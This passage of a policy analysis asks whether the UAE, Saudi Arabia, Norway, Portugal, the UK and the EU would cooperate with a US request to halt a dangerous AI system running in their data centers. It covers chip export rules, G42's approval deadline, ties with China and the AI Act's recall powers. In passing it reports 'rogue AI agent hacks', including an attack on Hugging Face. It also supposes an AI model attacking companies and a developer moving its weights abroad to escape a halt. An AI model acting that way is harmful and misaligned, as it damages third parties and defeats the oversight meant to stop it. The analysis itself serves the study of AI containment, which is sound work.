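In Europe most of the money is private, and the state's interest is mainly in jobs, taxes and the grid capacity it has committed to a site. Narvik is a partial exception. The Next Web (2026) reports that the project raised $790 million of debt from four commercial banks and Eksfin, Norway's state export finance agency. Eksfin would lose money only if a halt lasted long enough for the borrower to miss its payments. Aker, a Norwegian investment company that describes Nscale as its second-largest holding, would probably lobby Norwegian ministers.

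A month's halt would have little effect on Norway's public finances, and other buyers could use the electricity. A halt of several years would be more of a problem, since it could leave a large grid connection without a user.

There is nothing to shut down at Loughton. Microsoft has pulled out, and grid officials don't expect the site to have power until the 2030s, according to Sen in *Nvidia-Backed Nscale Warns It Needs More 'Financing' Amid $44.6B Anthropic Contract*. But Koopman notes that the British government championed the £2 billion project, so ministers may be wary of anything that would make it harder to find a new tenant.

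Britain's stake in protecting Anthropic may be smaller than Nscale's business with the developer suggests. The $44.6 billion covers four agreements, all signed on 25 August. A second building was still under negotiation when Nscale updated its prospectus in November. According to ServerNews' *Nscale ввела в эксплуатацию два ЦОД и 25 тыс. ИИ-ускорителей*, Anthropic exercised its right to negotiate for that building on 29 September, giving the companies 60 days to agree terms, and talks on a third building can begin only after they sign for the second.

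All of these buildings are in West Virginia, so the construction jobs and the grid connection are American. Britain has Nscale's head office but probably won't collect much tax on its profits soon, because Sen reports that the company lost $1.69 billion in the first nine months of 2026. Nscale had no binding commitments for the money it needs to fulfil the Anthropic contracts, and Mint reports that Anthropic can withdraw if Nscale misses the deadline for raising it.

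Halting Anthropic could still do damage in Europe. ServerNews puts Nscale's contracts at $105.8 billion, and the signed Anthropic agreements make up about 42% of that. If Anthropic stopped paying, Nscale might struggle to finance its projects in Norway and Portugal, even if no Anthropic model ever ran there. Norway and Portugal couldn't prevent this by refusing to help the United States, so they would do better to press for a short halt.

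## Gulf ambitions and dependence on the United States

The Emirates and Saudi Arabia care much less about a month's lost rent than about the next shipment of chips. Both governments want AI to be one of their main industries after oil, and neither can build it without American export permission. Both also rely on American military protection during a war with Iran. They would probably want to help Washington in an emergency, but they have more to bargain with than most small allies.

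### What the rulers want from AI

One aim of the Gulf states' investment in AI is income. At the price in Anthropic's contract with Nscale, about $16 million per megawatt per year, the 6 GW that Humain plans for 2034 would bring in $96 billion a year. Saudi Arabia earned roughly $220 billion from oil exports in 2024. The comparison overstates the gain from AI, since much of the revenue would pay for chips and the price of computing power will probably fall. But even a quarter of the $96 billion would be substantial new income.

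The United Arab Emirates also wants international standing in AI. It appointed a minister for AI in 2017 and announced an AI university in 2019, according to The National's *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security* (2026). G42 is meant to show that a company from outside the United States and China can matter at the frontier of AI.

The rulers also want systems they control. Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* (2025) traces G42's security arrangements to the Cloud Act, a 2018 US law under which American technology companies must give investigators customer data even if they store it abroad. The Emirates saw this as a loss of sovereignty. G42 now sells "sovereign AI" to governments and critical industries in the Middle East and Africa, promising they will keep legal and political control of whatever they run on its machines.

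Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, told EnterpriseAM that the region gains autonomy by making itself part of America's computing network. On this view, the more American companies rely on the Gulf, the harder it is for Washington to cut the Gulf off. The Emirati ambassador, Yousef Al Otaiba, said in May, "We are not hedging, we are not diversifying". G42 works with chip makers besides Nvidia, including AMD, Cerebras and Qualcomm, but these are also American, so buying from them does little to reduce its dependence on Washington.

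A government with this strategy would not want to look unreliable in an emergency. It would also be reluctant to show G42's customers that it switches systems off on American instructions. The damage to G42's reputation would depend on whose system was affected. An African ministry would probably worry much less about the halting of an American developer at America's request than about G42 handing over another ministry's files.

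Gulf governments may soon ask other countries for similar protection. EnterpriseAM reports that the Emirates are interested in "digital embassies", servers in another country that run a state's own work under that state's laws. Estonia keeps copies of government databases in Luxembourg on these terms, and Luxembourg's officials can't enter without Estonian approval. A government that wants such an arrangement has some reason not to be seen interfering with foreign customers' machines at home.

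### The July 2026 rule

Before July, BIS listed the Emirates among countries of concern for chemical and biological weapons (Country Group D:3) and missile technology (D:4). The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) removed the country from both groups and put it in A:5, which contains the closest US export control partners. According to *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran*, a Wall Street Journal report republished by Hindustan Times, the United States now treats the Emirates like European countries, South Korea and India.

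For advanced chips, however, BIS still enforces its license requirement there unless the recipient and all end users are on the approved list.

| Recipient in the Emirates | Advanced chips | Other sensitive goods, under a license exception | End date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, but not state-owned companies | No license needed | Yes | None stated |
| G42 and Core42 | No license needed | No | 6 April 2027 |
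| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries | No license needed | Yes | None stated |
| MGX | License needed; BIS intends to review applications favorably | No | – |
| Other companies, including Anthropic | License or approval needed | No, unless approved | – |

The American companies have better terms than the Emirati ones. If G42's approval lapsed, OpenAI and Oracle could still import chips for Stargate UAE in their own names, provided that G42 did not count as a recipient or end user. The site could keep growing, but American companies would presumably own the new machines. Washington could therefore punish Abu Dhabi without shutting its own companies out of the Emirates, which makes a threat to do so more credible.

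G42 was probably always going to get the smaller share of the chips. IBTimes UK's *Trump Family's $500 Million Crypto Deal Faces Fresh Questions* (2026) describes an earlier proposal to let the Emirates buy up to 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, about 100,000 of them for G42.

The demand that G42 and Core42 become US companies or reapply appears only in the rule's preamble. Under the binding text, their approval expires automatically on 6 April unless BIS gives notice, so Washington can end G42's access by taking no action.

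If G42 applies, the Secretary of Commerce has 30 days to decide, in consultation with the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. BIS then has five days to inform the company. G42 would need to apply by about the start of March to be sure of an answer before its approval expires. The officials will consider US national security and foreign policy interests, including G42's compliance record, and they could easily count a refusal to help with a dangerous AI system against the company. If the emergency came in February, the officials asking Abu Dhabi for help might well be the ones deciding on G42's application.

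BIS could also reverse the whole upgrade quickly. Export control law let it issue the July rule without public consultation, and the rule took effect four days before publication.

### Whether G42 becomes American

The Wall Street Journal reported in July that Emirati officials had indicated G42 planned to become a US company, mostly owned by US investors. But June Park, a political economist at Singapore Management University, told EnterpriseAM that Abu Dhabi is more likely to keep its present status than to restructure G42.

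It is unclear how seriously Washington means the clause. EnterpriseAM gives three readings from outside experts: the Trump administration wants a way out if chips leak to China, something to trade in later negotiations, or an American stake in the company like the one it took in Intel. In each case, Abu Dhabi has reason to stay on good terms with Washington until April.

Selling G42 to American owners would solve the chip problem but undermine the aim of sovereign AI, because the company would have to obey American warrants for data held anywhere in the world. Andrew Leber, a political scientist at Tulane University, told EnterpriseAM that this would "fatally compromise" the pitch to customers who want to be outside US law.

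How the question is settled will also affect Washington's future leverage. If G42 stayed Emirati and BIS renewed its approval for nine months at a time, Washington would have the same leverage before each deadline. An approval without an end date would weaken that leverage, because to end it Washington would have to visibly remove G42 from the list.

### Saudi Arabia's licenses

Saudi Arabia started with the same chip limit as the Emirates. In November 2025 the United States approved sales of up to 35,000 chips each to Saudi Arabia's Humain and the Emirates' G42. NDTV Profit's *US Approves Sale Of 35,000 AI Chips To UAE’s G42, Saudis’ Humain* reports that the approvals came in the week of Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman's visit to Washington and followed months of talks, partly about the risk that chips would reach China. Both companies had already made concessions over China's Huawei.

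The Emirates have since gained a standing status, while Humain still depends on licenses. Park told EnterpriseAM that Washington can revoke a Saudi license for a specific product or user, and that such a license "may be ephemeral".

The November approval also covers only a small part of what Humain wants to build. Together AI's planned Saudi site will have 120,000 chips in 250 MW. At that ratio, the 35,000 approved chips would use about 73 MW, while Humain is aiming for 1.7 GW in 2027. American tenants such as xAI and Amazon may obtain their own licenses for part of the difference, but Humain will need repeated US approvals for the rest.

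The legal difference between the two countries is limited, since BIS can revoke a status as well as a license. The main difference may be how quietly Washington can threaten each one. Removing the Emirates from A:5 would take a published rule, which would embarrass both governments, but an official could tell Riyadh in private that Humain's next license would be slow to arrive.

### Control over chips already installed

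BIS published another chip rule on 19 November. BIS (2026) says the rule was written by, and at the direction of, the Treasury and the National Security Council. It mainly concerns data centers abroad that rent computing power to companies based in, or with parent companies in, China, Macau and other countries under a US arms embargo. Exporters need a license to send chips to a data center if they know it provides such customers with more than a set amount of computing power, roughly that of 760 Nvidia H100s, an older chip.

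The control can also apply to chips already in place. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a foreign data center that later starts renting its chips to such customers above the threshold needs BIS authorization. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) says that sites already doing so have 90 days to obtain a license or "face future export restrictions".

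None of this would apply to an American developer using Stargate UAE for its own work. But BIS now claims some authority over how foreign data centers use their American chips, and it could try to write a similar rule for a model that the US government considered dangerous. Under such a rule, G42 or Humain would have a legal reason to stop the model and could expect penalties if they didn't.

The new rule seems to leave existing arrangements in the Gulf largely unchanged. The July rule already required a license for the Emirates, with the same kind of exception for approved recipients, although Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) calls the requirement new. BIS does not appear to have moved the April deadline. Saudi Arabia has long been in country group D:4, one of the groups for which the new rule restores license requirements, but BIS was already enforcing them there.

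The rule formally removes a Biden-era export control on the weights of advanced models, which BIS had already said it would not enforce. This could make it easier for a developer to take refuge, because Washington would have to use other powers to stop it from sending its weights to Abu Dhabi.

### The war with Iran

The Emirates and Saudi Arabia are under attack, and American forces help defend them. The Wall Street Journal reports that Emirati officials at first lobbied Washington not to start the war. After the Emirates bore the brunt of Iran's retaliation, they coordinated strikes with the United States and Israel. The Emirates have carried out dozens of airstrikes on Iran, intercepted hundreds of missiles and helped keep oil moving through the Strait of Hormuz.

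Washington eased chip exports to the UAE at least partly as a reward for this support. BIS's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) lists the country's support for Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran, as one reason for the July upgrade. According to the Journal, Emirati officials approached the White House again after the war began and were received more favorably than before. The two governments had agreed on chip exports in May 2025, so the war probably sped up and improved an existing deal.

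The Emirates joined the fighting before they got their reward. If they treated an AI emergency the same way, they would help first and ask for G42's renewal later, which would count as joining. The comparison is limited because Iran was bombing Emirati territory and Abu Dhabi had its own reasons to fight. An OpenAI model attacking companies in California would be much less urgent for Abu Dhabi.

Hosting American compute has also become more dangerous. After the March strikes on Amazon's data centers, Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had hit one in Bahrain because it "played a key role in providing intelligence to the US military", EnterpriseAM reports. Gulf governments can reasonably say they have already taken risks for American AI companies. They also need American air defenses to protect these sites.

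The United States seems very unlikely to withhold interceptors over a data center, not least because its own troops are stationed nearby, but Gulf rulers might still not want to take the risk. Adevărul's *Monarhiile din Golf se tem de anchetele democraților americani*, relaying the Washington Post, reported in mid-November that the war was in its ninth month with no clear end in sight. Iranian attacks had badly damaged American bases, and the Pentagon was reviewing its presence in the region. Gulf governments that fear an American withdrawal have a strong reason to help Washington.

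### The case for a fast yes

In Abu Dhabi, the United States could take its request to Sheikh Tahnoon alone. He is the national security adviser and controls G42, so he could both assess the danger and give the order, and he could get approval directly from the president, who is his brother. In Riyadh, the crown prince chairs the Public Investment Fund, the majority owner of Humain. Neither government would have to wait for a parliamentary vote, and a local court would be unlikely to stop either one.

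Because few people make the decision, the Emirates could answer a US request quickly, but the answer could be a refusal. Tahnoon's company, G42, would bear part of the cost of agreeing. He is still likely to agree, mainly because the requests that matter most in an emergency would cost little compared with what he could lose by refusing. Stopping one training run for a month might cost G42 tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, while losing access to new chips would end its plans to own a large part of the Emirates' AI infrastructure.

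Dependence on the United States also makes sheltering a developer less attractive, because the developer would need new chips every year or two to keep up with its rivals, and Washington would surely refuse to supply them.

US leverage will weaken as the chips arrive. Stargate UAE is still waiting for nearly all of the hardware for its planned 1 GW, so Abu Dhabi has a lot to lose from a cut-off today. Once the site is complete, a cut-off would take longer to do damage.

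### What the rulers could bargain with

The Emirates' pledge to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States is, at least on paper, their largest source of leverage. Abu Dhabi could slow its investments without saying so. But that would also hurt Abu Dhabi, which invests to earn a return and has to invest some of the money to get chips. According to Semafor, Washington approved the first chip exports under the 2025 deal, all for American companies, after the Emirates agreed to reciprocal investments.

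G42 (2025) promised to match in the United States whatever it builds in the UAE. EnterpriseAM reports that Core42 is expanding a site in New York State from 18 MW to 60 MW and has leased another 20 MW in Minneapolis. If the US and UAE governments came into conflict, American courts could act against these sites.

Gulf rulers are unlikely to expel American forces over a data center while Iran is firing missiles at their countries. But Washington needs the bases too, so it would hesitate to punish a host that took three days to answer a request instead of one. The bases therefore make it safer for Gulf states to delay, but do little to make refusing more attractive.

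Tahnoon also has a financial connection to the president's family. On 16 January 2025, four days before Trump's second inauguration, an Abu Dhabi company backed by Tahnoon agreed to pay $500 million for 49% of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency venture. Trump later reported receiving $263 million from the sale, according to the Wall Street Journal. Months after the deal, his administration approved advanced chip exports to the Emirates. World Liberty's spokesman told IBTimes UK that claims of a link were "100% false", and the White House denies any conflict of interest. The timing is suspicious but doesn't prove that the administration approved the exports in return for the investment.

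Saudi Arabia has a similar tie. In 2021, its sovereign wealth fund put $2 billion into Affinity Partners, the investment firm of Trump's son-in-law Jared Kushner.

These ties might help the rulers bypass the officials making a request. If the Commerce Department asked Abu Dhabi to halt a model on the basis of secret evidence, Tahnoon could take his objections to the White House and ask for better terms. That could easily take a day or two. The ties would help less if Trump himself had started the dispute and cared about winning it.

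American companies would also lobby for the Gulf. Microsoft and Silver Lake, an American private equity firm, both own shares in G42 and have influence in Washington. Soliman describes "a genuine lock-in effect" between the large American cloud companies and the region. The claim is mostly about the future. The Middle East has roughly 1 GW of data center capacity, with 2.2 GW under construction and 12 GW in planning, according to figures from the property company JLL cited by EnterpriseAM. Very little of the existing capacity serves the leading American developers, so losing access to the region would disrupt their expansion plans more than their current business.

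Together, these assets would help the rulers negotiate good terms for their cooperation, but I don't expect they would be enough to let the rulers refuse outright.

### After the midterms

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026. Gulf governments now expect a "damaging barrage of inquiries" into their dealings with Trump and his family, according to a Washington Post report quoted in Political Wire's *Middle East Monarchies Brace for Trump Corruption Probe* (2026). Adevărul reports that Democrats have warned the Saudi, Emirati and Qatari governments that refusing to cooperate could harm relations with Washington, but diplomats don't expect them to hand over private correspondence.

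The White House has warned Democrats that their planned investigations could amount to "blatant criminality", according to Arab News' *White House confronts Democrats over planned probes, claiming possible ‘criminality’* (2026). UNN's *U.S. Democrats Prepare Investigations into Billionaires in Trump’s Inner Circle*, citing The Guardian, reports that the inquiries are expected in 2027 and lists Musk and Nvidia's founder, Jensen Huang, among the likely subjects.

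After the election, the Commerce Department still decides who is on the approved list for chip exports, and Trump could veto a law that removed G42 from it. Soliman said before the election that he found it hard to imagine a full reversal of AI cooperation with the Gulf, even if Democrats took the House. But the new Congress meets in January, three months before G42's approval expires, and Democrats could make a renewal politically difficult. Tahnoon would have a better answer to his critics if the Emirates had just helped to stop a dangerous AI system.

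The new Congress gives Abu Dhabi a reason to delay if the dispute is political. Suppose Trump ordered action against a developer that had criticized him, and Democrats called the order an abuse of power. Helping him at once would strengthen the suspicion that Abu Dhabi does favors for the president's family, so it might ask for a formal written request or wait for an American court to rule. Trump's term ends in January 2029, about a year after Stargate UAE is due to reach 1 GW, and the site will still need new chips under his successor.

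## Whether China gives hosts an alternative

China could not replace most of what a Gulf host would lose by defying Washington. It can supply capable AI models immediately and new tenants fairly soon, but it probably has few training chips to spare and could not take over the Gulf's air defenses during a war. Chinese support could still make refusal somewhat less damaging. If Beijing shared Washington's alarm, however, the host might have no alternative.

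### What hedging can do in an emergency

In international relations, hedging means keeping useful ties with two rival powers to avoid depending wholly on either. It lies between balancing, which means arming or allying against a power, and bandwagoning, which means siding with it. *The Essence of Hedging* (Cheng-Chwee Kuik, 2008) examines how Malaysia and Singapore responded to China's rise. Both built up trade and diplomatic ties with China but kept defense ties with the United States, so they could profit if relations with Beijing went well and would have some protection if they didn't.

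Kuik argues that a state can hedge only if it faces no immediate threat that forces it to seek an ally's protection, and if neither ideology nor all-out rivalry between the great powers forces it to choose a side. The Emirates and Saudi Arabia do not currently meet the first condition because of the war with Iran. An urgent American request to stop a training run would also force a choice on at least that issue, because the host would have to either stop the run by the deadline or let it continue.

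In *Reassessing Hedging*, Darren Lim and Zack Cooper (2015) judge whether a state is hedging by whether it leaves its security alignment ambiguous. They don't count trade with a rival power as hedging, because almost every country trades with both sides. The Emirates have just fought alongside the United States, so by this standard they hedge much less than their business with China suggests.

Ties with China therefore help host states more in slow negotiations, such as the one over G42's chip approval, than in an emergency that lasts a few days.

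### Which Chinese ties remain

Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) described the Gulf states as close to China and as having little incentive to pick sides decisively. Some of those ties remain. EnterpriseAM reports that Huawei, China's largest maker of telecoms equipment and AI chips, has run a cloud business in Saudi Arabia since September 2023. Two Abu Dhabi state funds, the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority and Mubadala, still invest in China.

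G42 cut its ties with China because it wanted American technology. It had used Huawei equipment and owned shares in Chinese technology companies. In December 2023 its chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the Financial Times that G42 would phase out Chinese hardware because it could not work with both sides, and by February 2024 it had sold its Chinese investments. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 that April. According to ServerNews, G42 is thought to have promised the US government a complete break with China while preparing the Microsoft deal.

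Abu Dhabi gave up the Chinese partner at G42, which needed American chips, but kept its Chinese investments elsewhere. This is the best evidence of what it does when it has to choose between the United States and China. However, G42 had months to make the change and got a large investment in return, while a host facing an emergency might have only hours and no reward.

G42's break with Huawei would also be hard to reverse, because G42 would have to rebuild the relationship while running data centers designed around American hardware. Saudi Arabia has kept closer ties to Huawei, which already has staff and servers there. That could help the Saudi government keep some of its services online after a dispute with Washington, but an ordinary cloud business could not replace the large training clusters that Humain plans.

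### What China could supply

The timings below are rough judgments, and they assume that Beijing wants to help.

| What the host needs | What China could offer | How soon |
|---|---|---|
| Training chips | Huawei's Ascend chips, probably in small numbers | Months for a small cluster, years for 1 GW |
| Models | Open-weight models such as DeepSeek's | Days |
| Customers | Chinese AI companies looking for computing power | Weeks or months |
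| Protection | Weapons and diplomatic pressure on Iran | Years for a full air defense system |

EnterpriseAM reports that no rival yet matches Nvidia's Blackwell chips for training. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, estimated in April 2025 that Huawei's Ascend 910C had about a third of the performance of a Blackwell chip. Huawei makes up for this by linking several hundred chips into one system, which uses more than twice as much electricity as Blackwell chips for the same computation. The Gulf has plenty of energy, so this would be less of an obstacle there than in most places.

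Huawei's limited supply is a bigger problem. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei would make at most 200,000 AI chips that year and deliver most or all of them inside China. Stargate UAE would need about 480,000 chips to reach 1 GW, at the ratio of chips to power planned for Together AI's Saudi site. Bloomberg reported that when Huawei approached Gulf buyers in the summer of 2025, it was offering only a few thousand chips of an older model.

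These figures are more than a year old, and Huawei has planned new generations of chips since, so the gap may have narrowed. But China's own AI developers would compete with the Gulf for any extra supply. BIS also warned in May 2025 that using Ascend chips anywhere in the world could break US export rules, so a host that bought them would create a second dispute with Washington.

**Models.** China's strongest offer is in open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. Axios' *AI+ Government* reported this May that a US Commerce Department analysis had found DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese model, to be about eight months behind the best American models. The gap may have changed since, and it probably differs between tasks. An Emirati company that wanted to compete with OpenAI would certainly notice it, but a ministry that uses AI for translation or paperwork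 might hardly notice.

However, a host can get these models without defying Washington. The Emirates could download DeepSeek's model whether they joined, delayed or refused, so its availability gives them no reason to refuse. It may even make joining easier. If halting OpenAI took away a system that Emirati ministries used every day, the Emirates could run a Chinese model on the chips they already had.

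A host's reserve of downloaded Chinese models may not keep up with the frontier. Outlook Business' *China Or US?* reports that Beijing has been considering limits on foreign access to some of its advanced models. The Chinese government couldn't recall weights that a host had already downloaded, but it could stop companies from publishing the next version.

Chinese AI companies could probably replace departing American tenants within weeks or months. They can't freely buy Nvidia's best chips, so they would have good reason to rent the ones in Abu Dhabi. BIS tightened its rules against such rentals in November, but a host that Washington had already cut off from new chips would have less to lose by breaking them.

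This gives the Emirates some bargaining power. If Washington punished Abu Dhabi too harshly, Abu Dhabi would lose its main reason to keep Chinese companies off the American chips already installed there. US officials would presumably see this and avoid a complete cut-off over a delay of a few days. Letting Chinese companies use those chips would be a poor long-term plan, though, because the Emirates would get no new American chips or spare parts.

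China sells weapons to Gulf states, but a host couldn't adopt a new Chinese air defense system during a war. The system would need radars, interceptors and trained crews, all of which have to work with the American equipment already in place.

Beijing could instead put pressure on Iran, since China buys much of Iran's oil. It has reason to do so whether or not Abu Dhabi shelters an AI developer, because Iran is threatening China's oil supply. When Trump met President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen on 19 November, he described keeping energy flowing through the Strait of Hormuz as a mutual interest, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

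### Pax Silica and the draft letter

Washington is trying to make it harder for countries to work with both the US and China. It is doing this mainly through Pax Silica, a non-binding coalition launched in December 2025 to secure supply chains for AI, chips and critical minerals. The coalition has 26 member countries plus the European Union. The Emirates, Norway, Portugal and the UK belong to it, but Saudi Arabia and France do not.

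In July 2026, China launched a rival body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), based in Shanghai. The Straits Times' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body* lists Russia, Brazil and Serbia among the 29 founders. By late November, WAICO had 37 members, according to *Handshakes and the ‘Silicon Curtain’*, an editorial in Hong Kong's The Standard.

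On 14 August, Michael Martina of Reuters reported that the State Department had drafted a letter to the 35 countries that signed an American statement on AI in June, telling them they couldn't belong to both camps. "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing," department officials wrote, without naming China. The Next Web's *The US is about to tell 35 countries to choose* identifies Martina's article as the original report.

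Reuters couldn't establish when the department would send the letter, and it is still unclear whether it did. Kazakhstan was the only country known to have joined both groups in August, and The Standard still counted it in both three months later. If Washington did send the warning, the warning hasn't yet forced Kazakhstan, the most obvious target, to choose between the groups.

Reuters' finding also implies that the Emirates, a Pax Silica member, had not publicly joined WAICO, the Chinese body, by August. It doesn't show whether Saudi Arabia had joined, because Saudi Arabia is not in Pax Silica.

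The Emirates moved closer to Washington on 15 November by signing the San Francisco Declaration with nine other governments, including the UK. Business Standard's *India, US, 8 other nations sign declaration to safeguard AI supply chains* (2026) reports that the signatories called protecting AI supply chains a "shared endeavour" and planned five working groups, including one on AI security and resilience. Governments could use that group to agree in advance on how to handle a request to halt a developer, but nobody has announced a plan to do so.

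Signing the declaration is only weak evidence that a host would join US-led action. The coalition exists mainly to reduce dependence on China, which is a different commitment from helping to stop an American company. Signatories also keep up their own relations with Beijing. Within days, Australia agreed to a dialogue with China on AI safety and governance, and Singapore's prime minister promoted AI cooperation with China in healthcare and manufacturing, according to The Standard.

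Ian Bremmer, the president of Eurasia Group, argues in GZERO Media's *US plan to divide the world's AI alliances?* (2026) that many governments already worry about depending too much on the United States and can't be sure that Trump's policies will last. The Emirates' chip approval can lapse in April, so keeping a Chinese option open is a sensible precaution even if they never expect to use it.

### If Beijing opposes the action

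If China saw the American action as an attempt to control foreign data centers, it might reward a host for refusing to take part. It could offer investment, a first batch of chips and public support for the host's sovereignty. It would be especially interested in doing so if Washington acted for political or commercial reasons, because the host would then look like a victim of American bullying and China could win influence easily.

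China may not want a host to refuse to join US action against OpenAI, unless it expects to get access to the company's technology or to cause a lasting split between the Gulf and the United States. Halting OpenAI would give Chinese developers time to catch up with one of their strongest competitors, and a host that sheltered the company would take away that advantage. China might therefore criticize the United States in public and do very little for the host.

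China would have a clearer reason to support a host state that refused to join if the US-led action also covered Chinese models, as it would if the United States wanted every data center in the Gulf to stop running systems above a certain level of capability. Saudi Arabia would then have to consider Huawei's local business as well as Humain's American partners.

Abu Dhabi would have to know what Beijing was promising before it gave up its American chip supply, and negotiating even a generous offer could easily take longer than the emergency. The possibility of a Chinese offer is more likely to encourage a host to delay than to refuse to join.

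### If Beijing shares the alarm

If Beijing also thought the AI system was dangerous, it would have little reason to support a host that kept the system running. The host would face pressure from Washington with no prospect of Chinese help, and would find it almost impossible to defend sheltering the developer.

The US and Chinese governments now have some means of reaching a common view. They held their first AI dialogue during trade talks in September, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month, during Xi's state visit to Washington, they agreed to continue the dialogue in November and to set up a communication channel for AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

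Progress since then has been modest. Officials had not yet settled the details of the incident channel when Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*. It is unclear whether the November round of the dialogue took place separately from that summit. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that the two leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI systems make. Xi also called for cooperation to keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

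Neither statement commits China to support an American shutdown. Trump told other leaders at the same gathering that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, so he may not want to involve Beijing at all. Still, a short Chinese statement that the danger was real, or even silence from Beijing, would be enough to discourage a host from looking to China for help.

China would be most likely to share US alarm after visible harm, especially if Chinese companies were among the victims and could check the damage in their own records. Chinese officials would be harder to convince with secret evidence, because they might suspect a trick and US officials might not want to reveal how they had found the danger. A working incident channel would help, but probably not in its first few hours of use.

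The current US-China trade truce runs until 10 January 2027, and Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times. If the truce collapsed in January, Beijing would have more reason to use an AI dispute against Washington while Abu Dhabi was preparing for G42's April deadline.

### Do European hosts have a similar option?

The European hosts in this comparison have a weaker Chinese alternative than the Gulf states do. Norway, Portugal and the UK rely on NATO for their defense, and their largest AI sites serve or expect American customers. After the allied restrictions on Huawei's 5G equipment, their governments would find it politically difficult to fill a data center with Huawei's AI chips. They can use Chinese open-weight models, but these are available to any country.

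European governments are also uneasy about depending on Washington. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reports that several joined Pax Silica in June even as the White House was restricting their access to the most advanced American models. According to The Irish Times' *Trump arrives to protests in the Philippines* (2026), the EU has so far held back from the San Francisco Declaration because it wants assurance that accepting an American definition of sensitive technologies won't limit its freedom to regulate. China could do little to address that concern.

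## Whether European governments would follow or decide for themselves

The European Commission can have a model taken off the EU market, but it can't turn off a data center. National governments could turn one off within a day or two if they were convinced of the danger. The United States would therefore get help fastest from a national government such as Portugal's or Norway's, while the Commission would probably investigate first.

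### Who could order what

The European Commission is the EU's executive, and its AI Office enforces the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. Portugal and France are EU members. The UK and Norway are not, but Norway belongs to the European Economic Area (EEA), through which it adopts most of the EU's single-market law.

| Authority | Power over the model | Power over the data center |
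|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Can demand information, test the model and have it restricted or withdrawn in the EU | None under the AI Act's model rules |
| EU member state | Can't enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models | Can act under national security, criminal and energy law |
| UK | Has no equivalent of the AI Act | Can act under its own law |
| Norway | Depends on how the EEA and Norway adopt the AI Act | Can act under its Security Act |

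General-purpose models, like the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, can perform many different tasks. JD Supra's *The EU AI Act* explains that only the European Commission enforces the rules on these models, while national authorities handle most other cases. A Portuguese regulator that wanted one of OpenAI's models withdrawn under the AI Act would have to ask the Commission to do it.

The Commission could help mainly with sharing information, one of Washington's six possible requests. It could also partly meet a request to halt a named workload by having a model withdrawn from European customers. The other four requests would go to national governments.

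### What the AI Act allows

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. It would normally start with a request for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that each request must state its purpose, legal basis and deadline. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself.

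The AI Office must consult the AI Board, which represents the member states, before it evaluates a model. Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, the Office can then appoint independent experts and demand access to the model, including its source code, through a programming interface or other technical means. It can also open an evaluation to investigate a systemic risk (a danger of large-scale harm), especially after an alert from its panel of scientists.

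*Article 93* gives the European Commission its strongest power: it may request that a developer restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. Withdrawal stops further supply, while a recall also covers copies that customers already have. The article requires an evaluation before the Commission can demand measures to reduce a systemic risk, but not before a withdrawal, so in principle the Commission could skip the evaluation in an emergency. It would normally have to give the developer at least ten working days to respond, though EU law allows it to act first and hear the company afterwards if the matter is urgent.

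A developer that ignores the request faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, that would be up to €1.5 billion. The fine gives a company a strong reason to comply, but it doesn't prevent the company from continuing to run the model.

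So far the Commission has used only the mildest of these powers. By 31 July it was in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic about their hacking incidents (Foo, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, Reuters). The AI Office sent its first formal requests to developers on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*) or 29 August (Mondaq). On 11 September a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". According to Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, the Commission had not made this threat over specific incidents before.

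On 6 November, 108 days after OpenAI publicly acknowledged the attack on Hugging Face, the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic more detailed questions, including how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for tech sovereignty, disclosed the questions in Lisbon. She said the companies had reported incidents as the law requires, but the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press.

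The Commission moved at this pace when nobody was asking for an emergency halt. The attack was over by the time the Commission's powers took effect, and it would presumably act faster if a model were still doing damage. But it has few staff for this work. The Next Web reported that the unit holding the new powers had 36 people when they took effect, and Fortune (2026) reported that the AI Office was adding 38 staff to monitor AI companies.

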